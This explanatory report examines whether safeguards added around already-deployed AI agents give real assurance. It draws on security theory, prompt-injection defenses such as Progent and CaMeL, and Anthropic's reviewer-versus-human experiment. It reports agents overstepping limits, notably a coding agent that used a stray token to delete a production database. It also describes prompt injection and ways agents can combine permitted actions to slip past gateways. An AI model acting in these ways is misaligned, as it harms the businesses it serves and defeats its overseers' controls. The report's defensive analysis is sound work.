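# Whether bolt-on controls give real assurance for AI agents already in use

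## What are bolt-on controls, and what would count as assurance?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, databases or a command line. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with chatbots, which interact only with their users, and with traditional programs, which cannot adapt to a loosely worded task. An agent can take a vague request, work out the steps and act on the outside world, for example by buying goods on a website.

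Many organizations deployed AI agents first and added safeguards later. A bolt-on control is a safeguard that an organization adds around an agent already in use, without rebuilding the agent. Assurance is justified confidence that a stated claim about a system holds, based on evidence others can check. How much assurance bolt-on controls can provide is an open question.

A hypothetical retailer has a support agent that reads customer records, sends email and issues refunds. The support team gave the agent its shared login and put the agent into use. Months later, the company adds a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and its tools that can allow, block or record each request. The gateway blocks any single refund above $500. The company also adds a reviewing model (a separate AI model that rates each proposed action and blocks those it rates as dangerous), a rule that an employee must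 approve refunds above $100, and logs. The agent's model, instructions and tools stay the same.

### How agents came to run on borrowed accounts

Shared logins like the one in this example are common. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how people share their own passwords with agents, give them long-lived access keys and broad access, and run them on local machines under a human user's account. These are quick ways to get an agent working, and managers want to see returns. But an access key works for anyone who holds it, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. When an agent acts under an employee's name, the records no longer show which of the two did what.

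Company account systems also suit agents badly. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, points out that these systems assume long-lived human accounts, while agents may exist briefly, update themselves and act for many users at once. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. In March, the OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for digital identity, told NIST that current practice frequently violates foundational security principles. NIST was still working out principles for managing agent identity in late October, when it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), although companies had already been using agents for a year or more.

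*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agent products as of 31 December 2025. To qualify, a product had to work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal through at least three autonomous tool calls, change things in its environment, and handle under-specified tasks. Thirteen are enterprise platforms, on which a retailer might build a refund agent, for example. The Index grades autonomy from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user only watches. People make most of the choices while designing an agent on an enterprise platform. Once deployed, the agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, and a new email or a changed database record can trigger it with nobody involved during the task.

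Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 products and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Enterprise platforms had the largest share missing, at 69 of 104. Only nine products had documented sandboxing, nine had no documented guardrails, and 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Platforms for building agents generally offer guardrails as optional modules and leave the customer to set them up. The researchers read public material and did not test the products, so some may have undocumented safeguards, but buyers cannot check for them.

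Broad access can let an agent do damage outside its assigned task. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry records that the agent, a Cursor product reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in a staging environment, a copy meant for testing. It found an access token on disk and used it to delete the live data. In heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the founder says PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains and had no warning that it could also delete production data.

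Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, explained that customers who deleted data through its dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through its API, which the agent used, were immediate. Railway recovered the database and then extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions. The added delay is a bolt-on control in the strict sense, since nobody changed the agent.

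The facts of the other case are disputed. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business had an interruption in one region to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending. According to LeadDev's summary, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to delete and recreate an environment, causing an interruption of roughly 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, "not AI", and specifically a misconfigured role. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. TechTarget noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Techstrong IT cites reports that AI systems at the company had held permissions comparable to those of human IT staff. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access. Whether the model or the role was at fault,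 the role's permissions determined how much damage was possible.

### The controls that companies add

Most retrofits draw on the same eight measures. The measures differ in what information they receive and whether they can act before harm occurs.

| Control | What reaches it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and identity | A list of agents, each with its own account and a named owner | Nothing directly; it allows the company to trace and cut off one agent |
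| Gateway | Requests that travel through it | A forbidden request, before it reaches the tool |
| Permission rules | The account, the tool and sometimes the amount or record | Any action outside the agent's grant |
| Sandbox | Code and commands that the agent runs in an isolated environment | Effects on files and networks outside that environment |
| Reviewing model | The proposed action and whatever context the company supplies | Actions that it rates as dangerous |
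| Human approval | A request, often in the agent's own words | Actions that the approver refuses |
| Logging | A record of what the agent did | Nothing at the time; it helps with investigation and repair |
| Off switch | An order from a person or an alarm | Further actions, but not completed ones |

Some of these controls work poorly without the others. If the refund agent shares a login with the support team, the company cannot revoke the agent's access without locking out the staff. For this reason, *What a first-class agent identity actually is*, from DataRobot, which sells agent software, lists independent revocation as one of the four parts of an agent's identity, along with a distinct account, narrow permissions and a clear owner. The product itself can also limit how a company stops an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that on some enterprise platforms the only options are to stop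 every agent or withdraw the deployment, and that four products had no documented stop option although they run autonomously.

NIST warns that human approval is prone to consent fatigue, in which people who face a stream of requests learn to click "allow" to keep the work moving. Chan and colleagues add that an automated system can review requests instead, which eases the load on people but uses computing power, and that a reviewer that uses less computing power may catch less. They also describe rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions. Railway's 48-hour delay is one example, but the retailer has no equivalent for an email that has gone to the wrong customer.

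### Existence, effect and guarantee

When the retailer tells an auditor that its refund agent is "under control", it could be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

The first level is that a control exists. If a company has bought a reviewing model and switched it on, a configuration file is enough to prove it. Much of what vendors publish shows only this. HubSpot, whose Breeze platform lets businesses build agents from templates, names the protection layer it uses and the firm that ran its penetration tests, but Staufer and colleagues found no methodology or results. A company that offers an auditor nothing more could be accused of compliance theater, meaning controls that satisfy a checker without reducing harm.

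A measured effect is a larger claim. Suppose the retailer replays 1,000 harmful refund requests and the reviewing model blocks 900. Its catch rate, the share of dangerous actions it stops out of those that reach it, is 90 percent on those requests. An outsider would still want to know who wrote the requests, which version of the model judged them and how many honest refunds it blocked. The 100 that got through are part of the residual risk, the risk that remains with the controls in place.

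A guarantee holds in every case within stated assumptions. "No single refund above $500 goes out" can be one, because the gateway only has to compare two numbers. The assumptions are harder to secure. Every refund must pass through the gateway, the agent must be unable to alter the gateway, and no second key to the payment system can be left in a file where the agent might find it. Security engineers use the term "reference monitor" for a checkpoint that meets such conditions and is simple enough to verify. Railway's delay did not meet the first condition, because it covered the dashboard and the agent at PocketOS went through the programming interface. Even a sound guarantee can cover little. The $500 rule does not stop a wrongful refund of $499, so other controls have to catch it.

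Much of the confusion arises because assurance is possible for each of these claims. An auditor can be certain that a reviewing model is running without knowing anything about how well it works. Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, describes "trust assurance" as the measures that give security teams confidence that controls are predictable, transparent and effective. People outside the team can rely on that confidence only as far as they can inspect the evidence for it. Staufer and colleagues warn of "false assurance" where regulators and buyers rely on documents about the model alone, since an agent's risks also depend on its tools and on how much autonomy the deploying company gives it.

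### Where the harm comes from

A claim about a control should also name the kind of harm it covers. The agent may err or overreach, for example by refunding the wrong customer or repeating a payment after a network fault. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells agent controls, and the count cannot give a failure rate without the number of agents in use, but it is enough to show that such accidents deserve attention.

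In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in material the agent reads, to get the agent to follow them. Any customer email the refund agent receives could contain such instructions. In 2025, security researchers found that Perplexity's Comet browser could treat content on a malicious web page as commands, according to Staufer and colleagues.

The operator may also be at fault. An employee could have the agent send refunds to friends, or the retailer could instruct it to stall customers who are owed money. The gateway and logs may expose the employee, but they offer little protection against the retailer, which can rewrite the gateway's rules and decide who reads the logs. Chan and colleagues propose tying an agent's actions to a person or company that can answer for them. This works only if someone outside the company can use that link.

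Evidence about one of these harms does not carry over to the others. A reviewing model that catches honest mistakes may still miss an attack, because an attacker can reword an email until it gets through. The $500 cap, however, works the same way for mistakes and injected instructions, as long as the operator leaves it in place.

### The dispute over external control

Chan and colleagues argue for controls outside the agent. Training a model to behave well is useful, they say, but companies may need further assurances because it is so hard to make models robust against attack. They compare this to road safety, where driver training works alongside traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. If something outside the agent restricts its interactions, it also restricts the harm the agent can do, whatever the model was "thinking". NIST similarly holds that guardrails in the model alone are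 not yet equipped for the security problems agents raise, and that agents need their own credentials with tightly limited permissions. DataRobot, which has a product to sell, argues for limiting the space in which an agent can act because nobody can predict its every action.

The opposing view is that such measures leave the agent's reasoning untouched. It appears in Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, from an analyst firm that advises companies on what to buy. Forrester grants that credentials, logs and approvals are useful, but argues that an agent can combine permitted actions into a forbidden result. It offers five tests:

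- An agent under a $1,000 limit makes a $5,000 payment as five transfers.
- An agent with access to individual customer records compiles 200 of them into a database that no user may export.
- Five agents each obey a limit of one message a day, and the same customer receives five.
- An agent seeking approval for a supplier leaves out a pending lawsuit and a failed audit.
- An agent asked for the cheapest compliant hosting service recommends one that costs 40 percent more because it is faster to set up.

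The refund agent is vulnerable to the first of these. It could pay out $2,000 as twenty refunds of $100, none of which would reach the cap or require approval.

Data Protection Report objects instead to the timing. It compares governance added after development to a Band-Aid and argues that an agent's permitted workflows and tool calls should be fixed in ordinary code from the start, much as a modern airliner's control system limits what the pilot can make the aircraft do. Its authors are lawyers who suggest that a company's attorney may be its best line of defense, so they have an interest here too. But their remedy also operates outside the model's reasoning, and Chan and colleagues defend external controls without saying that a company should add them late. The two positions are closer than their language suggests, and a fixed limit on tool calls could satisfy both if the company had built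 it in before launch.

The disagreement with Forrester is deeper, although Forrester's own discussion narrows it. Forrester describes a product design that ties each payment to an invoice and permits only one payment per invoice, which would catch the split transfer without any knowledge of the agent's plan. The same approach should work for the record downloads and the repeated messages if the control keeps a running count across requests and agents. Forrester regards all five problems as unsolved in current products, and adds that a company that buys an agent from a vendor may be unable to see the agent's plans at all. External controls may be the only ones available to such a company. They are weakest in the last two tests, because a running count can't reveal that the agent left out a lawsuit or drifted from the question it was given. The retailer would have to rely on a reviewing model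 or a person to judge those cases.

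## Which rules can a control outside the agent guarantee?

A control can guarantee a rule only if the agent cannot bypass it and the control receives enough information to recognize an action that would break the rule. Security researchers studied both requirements decades before companies began using AI agents. Their results explain why the retailer's gateway can guarantee a limit on refunds but not that the money goes to the right people.

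### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's advice on protecting such computers from their own users. The panel recommended building on a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use a program, file or device against a list of what the user may do. The monitor must handle every request, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyze and test completely.

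A Honeywell system of the time met none of these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off, so some requests went unchecked. Treating the operating system as part of the checkpoint did not help, because the operating system contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it.

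Whether every request from the refund agent goes through the checkpoint depends on credentials. No key or login within the agent's reach, including the support team's shared login, may open the payment system directly. The retailer can arrange this by keeping the payment key inside the gateway and giving the agent a token that only the gateway accepts. It can then test every credential on the agent's machine directly against the payment system, and every attempt should fail. A search like this at PocketOS could have found the stray token before the coding agent did.

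The agent must be unable to change the records the gateway checks, as well as the gateway's own code, rules and settings. Suppose the retailer refines its rule to "no refund above $500 without a matching order". If the shared login also lets the agent create orders, the agent can create a matching order and the gateway will then allow the refund.

A rule that compares two numbers and looks up an order is small enough to verify, but a reviewing model isn't, because nobody can test its response to every possible request. If testers fail to fool the model, a request they didn't try still might. Anderson made the same point about teams hired to break into computers. If they fail, the owner still does not know whether the system is secure.

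A control can also receive every request and still let some bad ones through. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a control layer for robots and offers a proof that every action passes through it. In 1,000 randomized simulation trials, the layer stopped 96.2 percent of unauthorized actions. The proof covers only the route that actions take, so it does not guarantee that the layer will stop every unauthorized action.

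Anderson saw "little chance" of securing a system by retrofit if its designers had not planned for security from the start. But the report allowed an exception that matters for agents. The Air Force could install a secure query system on a flawed Honeywell machine, as long as the query system checked every reference to the database and its users could only run queries, not write their own programs. Even then, someone who built or maintained the software could have hidden a way in.

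The refund agent is like those query users because it needs only a few named tools. A coding agent with a command line is more like a user who can write programs. If a gateway blocks one of its tools, the agent may be able to write a script that does the same thing. The retailer therefore has a better chance of adding a real guarantee to its refund agent than a software company has with a coding agent.

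### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules a control like the gateway can enforce if it meets all of Anderson's conditions. The paper models a run of a program as a finite or infinite sequence of steps, and a system as the set of all runs it could produce. A policy is any yes-or-no condition on that set. The monitor follows a single run, with no information about future steps or other possible runs, and halts it if the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and reference monitors both fit this description.

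Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. In the technical sense used here, a safety property is a rule whose every breach happens at an identifiable step and cannot be repaired by any later step. The proof has three parts and starts from the test *p* that the monitor applies to a run.

1. The monitor judges each run by itself. A system therefore obeys the policy exactly when *p*(σ) holds for every run σ that the system can produce.
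2. The monitor cannot look ahead. If the steps so far fail the test, the run might end there, so the monitor must halt it even if later steps would have put things right. In symbols, if *p*(τ) fails for a finite run τ, then *p*(τσ) fails for every continuation σ.
3. The monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. If *p*(σ) fails, then *p* already fails for the first *i* steps of σ, for some finite *i*.

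It follows that every forbidden run begins with a finite stretch that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property.

"No refund above $500 without a matching order" is a rule of this type, because any breach happens when the agent requests the refund. A rule may also depend on earlier steps. Basin and colleagues (2012) classify history-based access rules as enforceable, so a gateway that keeps a running total can stop the split payments in Forrester's first test.

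A monitor cannot enforce the rule "Pay every valid claim eventually." However long the agent has delayed, it might still pay, so it never reaches a step at which it has definitely broken the rule. In Schneider's similar example from online commerce, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

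Some safety properties are unenforceable too. If the retailer promises to answer every claim within 24 hours, a breach happens at a definite moment, but the gateway cannot keep the deadline from passing. Schneider's monitor works by blocking the next step, so it cannot stop events that the agent does not control.

The monitor also needs a test that a computer can carry out. It couldn't enforce "Refund only deserving customers", because nothing in the request, the order record or the customer's email settles who deserves the money. This is so even though the rule looks like a safety property, since each breach would be a particular refund. The retailer could instead require a warehouse scan of the returned goods. A gateway can enforce that, but it would deny a refund to a customer whose parcel never arrived and give one to a customer who sent back stones instead of the goods.

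Finally, someone has to work out which operations a rule covers. Schneider discusses a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file, and warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden. The refund agent might compensate a customer with a refund, store credit, a discount code or a free replacement. A cap on the refund tool alone doesn't limit the other three, even if the gateway enforces it perfectly.

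### Monitors that can hold actions back

Schneider's result applies to monitors that can only let a step through or halt the run. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own. They require that a monitor's output always obey the rule, and that the monitor leave a run that already obeys the rule effectively unchanged. Under those requirements, the more powerful monitors can enforce every safety property that a halting monitor can, and some rules that are not safety properties.

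The monitor gains this power by holding back a series of actions while letting the program proceed as if they had taken effect. Once the series is complete and valid, the monitor releases all of it, much as a database commits a transaction. This method can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties, rules that allow an endless run exactly when they allow infinitely many of its finite opening stretches. One of their examples is the rule that a program must eventually perform an audit if it does anything at all.

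The retailer might require every refund to have an entry in the accounts. A gateway that can only halt the agent handles this rule poorly when the refund comes first, because the books do not balance yet. A gateway that can delay actions holds the refund until the agent submits the entry, then releases both.

The method fails when an action has to reach the outside world before the run can continue. Ligatti and colleagues use email as their example. A monitor cannot withhold a message until it sees what the program does with the reply, because no reply will come until the message is sent. If the refund agent emails a customer to ask for a photograph of the damage, the gateway must allow or block that email before the outcome of the claim is known. The monitor may also be unable to insert an action that needs a secret key it does not have.

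### Rules that compare runs

Even a monitor that can hold actions back works on one run at a time, but some important rules depend on how one run compares with another. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) discusses noninterference, a secrecy rule under which the commands of highly cleared users must have no effect on what other users observe. Checking whether a run obeys this rule requires knowing what would have happened in a second run without those commands.

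A rule that refund decisions must not depend on a customer's nationality has the same structure. A single refusal looks the same whether or not nationality played a part. The retailer would have to test the system by submitting pairs of claims that differ only in nationality and comparing the results, which a gateway cannot do as each request arrives.

Rules about averages over all runs also fall into this group. Clarkson and Schneider note that a limit on mean response time across all runs is not a property of individual runs, since a slow response may be acceptable if the rest are fast. Likewise, no individual refund breaks the rule "at most 1 percent of refunds are wrong," though a company can use measurements to support a claim that it follows the rule.

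Blocking more runs never breaks a safety property, but it can break an information-flow rule and make secrecy worse. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a program unpredictably chooses to output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is. If the program is restricted to outputting the secret bit, every output reveals the secret. A gateway could cause a similar problem by refusing refunds only to customers on a confidential fraud list, because any customer it refused could infer that they were on the list.

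A company can still prevent many leaks by enforcing a stricter rule than it needs. For example, it could forbid the agent to send any outside email after it has opened another customer's record. That rule is a safety property, and a gateway that covers every way the agent can send email can enforce it. But the gateway will also block harmless replies.

### Sorting the retailer's rules

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, offers a rubric for deciding which requirements belong in a control that acts while an agent is running. It has six criteria:

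- whether the control must act before the harm occurs;
- whether a machine can observe the relevant facts before the action;
- whether someone can write the requirement as a crisp rule;
- how much social or ethical judgment the decision takes;
- how hard a mistake is to undo;
- whether the control leaves clear evidence of what it decided.

Koch applies the rubric to an agent that buys supplies for a company. Human approval for purchases above €5,000 rates as highly enforceable, as does a rule that only approved vendors may receive orders. A requirement that supplier rankings be "fair, explainable, and contestable" rates low, and Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review.

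Koch acknowledges that the rubric is a design aid that still needs testing on real deployments. It also combines two questions that the retailer should keep separate. How much the retailer needs a check before an action depends on when the harm would occur and how hard it would be to undo. Whether such a check is possible depends on whether the facts are observable and the rule is crisp. An irreversible action that depends on a judgment about fairness scores high on need and low on feasibility, and averaging the two scores would hide the fact that a badly needed check is hard to build.

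The table applies these distinctions to the refund agent. A "yes" assumes that the gateway meets Anderson's conditions.

| Rule | Can a gateway guarantee it? | Reason or alternative |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above $500 without a matching order | Yes | The agent must be unable to create or edit orders |
| No customer receives more than $500 in a month | Yes | The gateway needs a running total across all agents and all forms of payment |
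| Every refund has an entry in the accounts | Yes, if it can hold refunds back | It releases the refund and the entry together |
| Every claim gets an answer within 24 hours | No | It can alert staff as the deadline approaches |
| Refund decisions do not depend on nationality | No | The company can test matched pairs of claims |
| Only deserving customers receive refunds | No | The company can enforce a substitute, such as a warehouse scan, and review the rest |

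### Writing the rules for an agent's tools

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing enforceable rules. Each rule names a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the software pauses to ask the user. For the retailer, the trigger would be a refund request, the condition an amount above $500 with no matching order, and the response to stop.

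Developers attach the software to the agent's working loop, where it can intervene before an action, after a result comes back and when the agent finishes. It can stop the agent, ask the user, run a preset action or prompt the agent's model to reconsider. Only a stop gives the company a guarantee that doesn't depend on a later judgment. Checking the conditions took a few milliseconds in the experiments.

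Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on agents that run code, control household robots and drive simulated cars. The rules caught more than 90 percent of the unsafe code. With the rules in place, the robot agent carried out no hazardous instructions in any of ten categories, including fire and electric shock. It completed 54.26 percent of the safe tasks with the rules and 58.62 percent without them. The rules changed some runs that they should have left alone by the standard of Ligatti and colleagues.

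The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the test sets, so the results show how well rules can cover dangers that the rule writers already know about. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model were less reliable. For the robot, they had a recall of 70.96 percent, so they missed about three hazards in ten. One rule meant to protect configuration files covered only the files listed in its examples. Another, meant to prevent dangerous pouring, banned all pouring, including watering houseplants. The software applied every rule consistently, whether or not the rule was sound.

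An agent that handles many kinds of task needs different permissions for each. It may need to send email for one request but not for the next. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having a language model write a policy for each task.

The policy lists which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary code checks every call against the list, applies prohibitions before permissions, and blocks anything that matches no rule. As the agent learns more, the language model may propose a new policy. A solver, a program that settles logical questions mechanically, then checks whether the new policy would allow any call the old one blocked. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically.

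If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, an automatic change from *P* to *P′* must satisfy *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*). Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning the agent's permissions cannot grow unless someone approves. It does not ensure that the original permissions were wise. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them.

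### What AgentDojo measures

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection. The benchmark gives an agent ordinary tasks in banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work, and plants malicious instructions in the data that the agent's tools return. Researchers report how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's.

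Without a defense, 39.9 percent of attacks on an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded. Progent reduced this to 1.0 percent, and the agent did its ordinary tasks about as well as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent, and most of the attacks that still succeeded involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

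Shi and colleagues obtained the 1.0 percent result by having the system approve every request for wider permissions, to simulate a careless user, so the figure does not measure the effect of monotonic confinement. Most of the protection came from the initial policy, which the model wrote before reading anything an attacker could alter. Without later changes, that policy reduced attack success to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 percent of policy changes needed approval, but that does not show how carefully a busy employee would review them.

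These results may not carry over to the refund agent. Progent's threat model assumes an honest user and an attacker who can only plant text in outside material. An injected command to forward someone's inbox is easy to block when the user asked only for a summary. At the retailer, the customers who write the emails may be attackers, and the agent's job is to give customers refunds, so an attacker and an honest customer want the same tool call. A false claim for $90 stays within the permissions the task requires, and Shi and colleagues exclude attacks of that kind.

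Progent also supports fixed policies, which would serve the retailer better. A person writes these, they apply to every task, and no policy written by the model can override their prohibitions. The $500 rule should be one of them, because it would then hold even if the model wrote a poor policy for a particular claim, as long as the agent had no other route to the payment system. Whether that condition holds depends on how the company installs Progent. One version runs as a proxy, a relay between the agent and its outside tools. It needs no change to the agent's code, but it cannot check tools built into the agent. The other version covers those tools, but a developer has to add a few lines to the agent's code.

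### Separating the plan from the data

Progent checks which tool an agent calls and with what arguments, but it does not track where an argument came from. A bank account number copied from a malicious email looks the same to Progent as one copied from a customer's file. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is built to tell them apart.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up to that work, describes the steps. One language model receives the user's trusted request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A separate model reads untrusted material, such as emails, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls, and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the arguments and their labels, and allows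 or denies the call.

Suppose the retailer used CaMeL. The plan might extract an order number from the customer's email, look up the order, check the return and refund the card on file. An email containing the words "also send $400 to this account" could not add a step, because the model that wrote the plan never read the email. The email could still corrupt the order number that the second model extracts. A policy could limit the damage by requiring the card number to come from the order database. The customer could still lie about the broken vase, since CaMeL does not check whether the email is true.

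*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that, on AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks while the agent's task performance remained comparable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure than three simpler defenses: limiting the agent to preselected tools, marking off untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after each result. The 2026 paper describes the loss in task success as comparatively modest and says this loss should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

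Two follow-ups from the autumn of 2026 extend the design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies it to systems of several cooperating agents. In one example, malicious text reaches both a database agent and the coordinating agent, but CaMeL keeps it from changing what either does next.

*CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs. The limits in Schneider's theorem do not apply to this control, because the theorem covers monitors that know only the steps of the current run. A control that can read the program in advance can examine all its possible runs, including whether a required step will eventually happen. An ordinary agent has no comparable plan to read, because it chooses each action after seeing the result of the last.

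### Is CaMeL a bolt-on control?

A bolt-on control, as defined here, leaves the agent unchanged, so CaMeL does not qualify. In an ordinary agent, the model repeatedly reads the latest result and picks an action. CaMeL replaces that loop with a plan written in advance, a second model and an interpreter. Shi and colleagues also say that CaMeL requires changes to an agent's internal architecture and affects its usefulness. They have a competing system to promote, but the descriptions in *CaMeLoT* and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* support their point about architecture.

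The retailer could keep its language model, payment system and order database, and perhaps most of its tools. But it would still be building a new agent, and would have to test again whether the agent handled ordinary claims properly. If it had bought the agent from a vendor, it might have no access to the loop.

CaMeL also needs a trusted request from which to write its plan, but the refund agent starts work in response to an untrusted email. The retailer would have to supply a standing instruction, such as "process this claim under the returns policy", and the plan could not change in response to anything unusual in the email. For routine refunds, the result would be close to the fixed workflow that the lawyers at Data Protection Report recommend. Unusual claims would probably have to go to a person.

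A company that cannot rebuild its agent can still apply part of the idea. Without CaMeL's labels, the gateway can check where a refund is going by looking up the order and comparing the card on file with the one in the request. This works with the existing agent, but it does not extend to free text. If the agent copies a sentence from one customer's record into an email to another customer, the gateway receives only the finished message, with no label to show where the sentence came from.

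## How much do automated reviewers and human approvers catch?

The retailer's gateway cannot make some judgments, such as who deserves a refund, so a reviewing model or an employee has to make them. Neither is guaranteed to be right, and the retailer can only measure how often each stops dangerous actions and how often it stops harmless ones.

Some of the most detailed published figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It originally asked users to approve most commands and file changes. Anthropic later added auto mode, in which a second model makes most of those decisions, and made it the default on several paid plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in auto mode on every plan when used in a terminal or VS Code.

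### How auto mode reviews an action

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewing model checks shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and tasks handed to other agents. It does not check tools that only read or search files. Anthropic also exempts edits to files inside the project folder, reasoning that developers can inspect and undo them through version control.

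The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewing model to approve an action. It also removes tool results, because an attacker could plant instructions in them. A separate scanner checks those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. The reviewing model therefore lacks some facts. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewing model cannot tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

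The review has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent. But the second stage also released some dangerous actions that the filter had flagged, which raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 percent on a small set of real cases. Anthropic accepted more risk in exchange for fewer interruptions.

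Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the default rules, which block actions such as running code downloaded from the internet, sending sensitive data to outside addresses, deploying to production and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. A company can add rules and name the systems it trusts. The reviewing model must also judge whether the user authorized the action. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

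When the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if it is running unattended. The refund agent runs unattended, so the retailer would have to decide who receives these cases.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared this reviewing model with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never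 ran. Auto mode then reviewed the same commands.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and auto mode stopped 937 (89 percent). The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 12 to 16 percent for the testers and 87 to 91 percent for auto mode, so chance cannot explain the gap. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed.

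People stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a likely cause, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic does not give the size of either group, so readers can't calculate margins of error for these figures.

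The margins of error for the main result cover only sampling error. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing at stake. Every swapped-in command was clearly dangerous, which should favor a model that works from a list of dangerous actions. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode refused during the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells auto mode, which did better than the testers.

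A smaller independent experiment found that people were far more alert. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that handled email, purchases and personal data. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second relied on automated review, and a third wrote standing rules in advance.

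The group with standing rules blocked about 40 percent of the overreach. The people who approved each action blocked about 60 percent (20.1 percentage points more), and automated review blocked about 54 percent (14.5 points more). The difference between those two is too small for a study of this size to establish. The standing rules did badly because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

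Yan's participants may have caught more because bad requests were common, they practiced on examples first, and the actions concerned everyday matters they could understand. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command among many routine ones. Neither experiment isolates these causes, but an employee who approves refunds is probably in a position closer to the testers', since most requests will be legitimate.

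### Harm in real sessions

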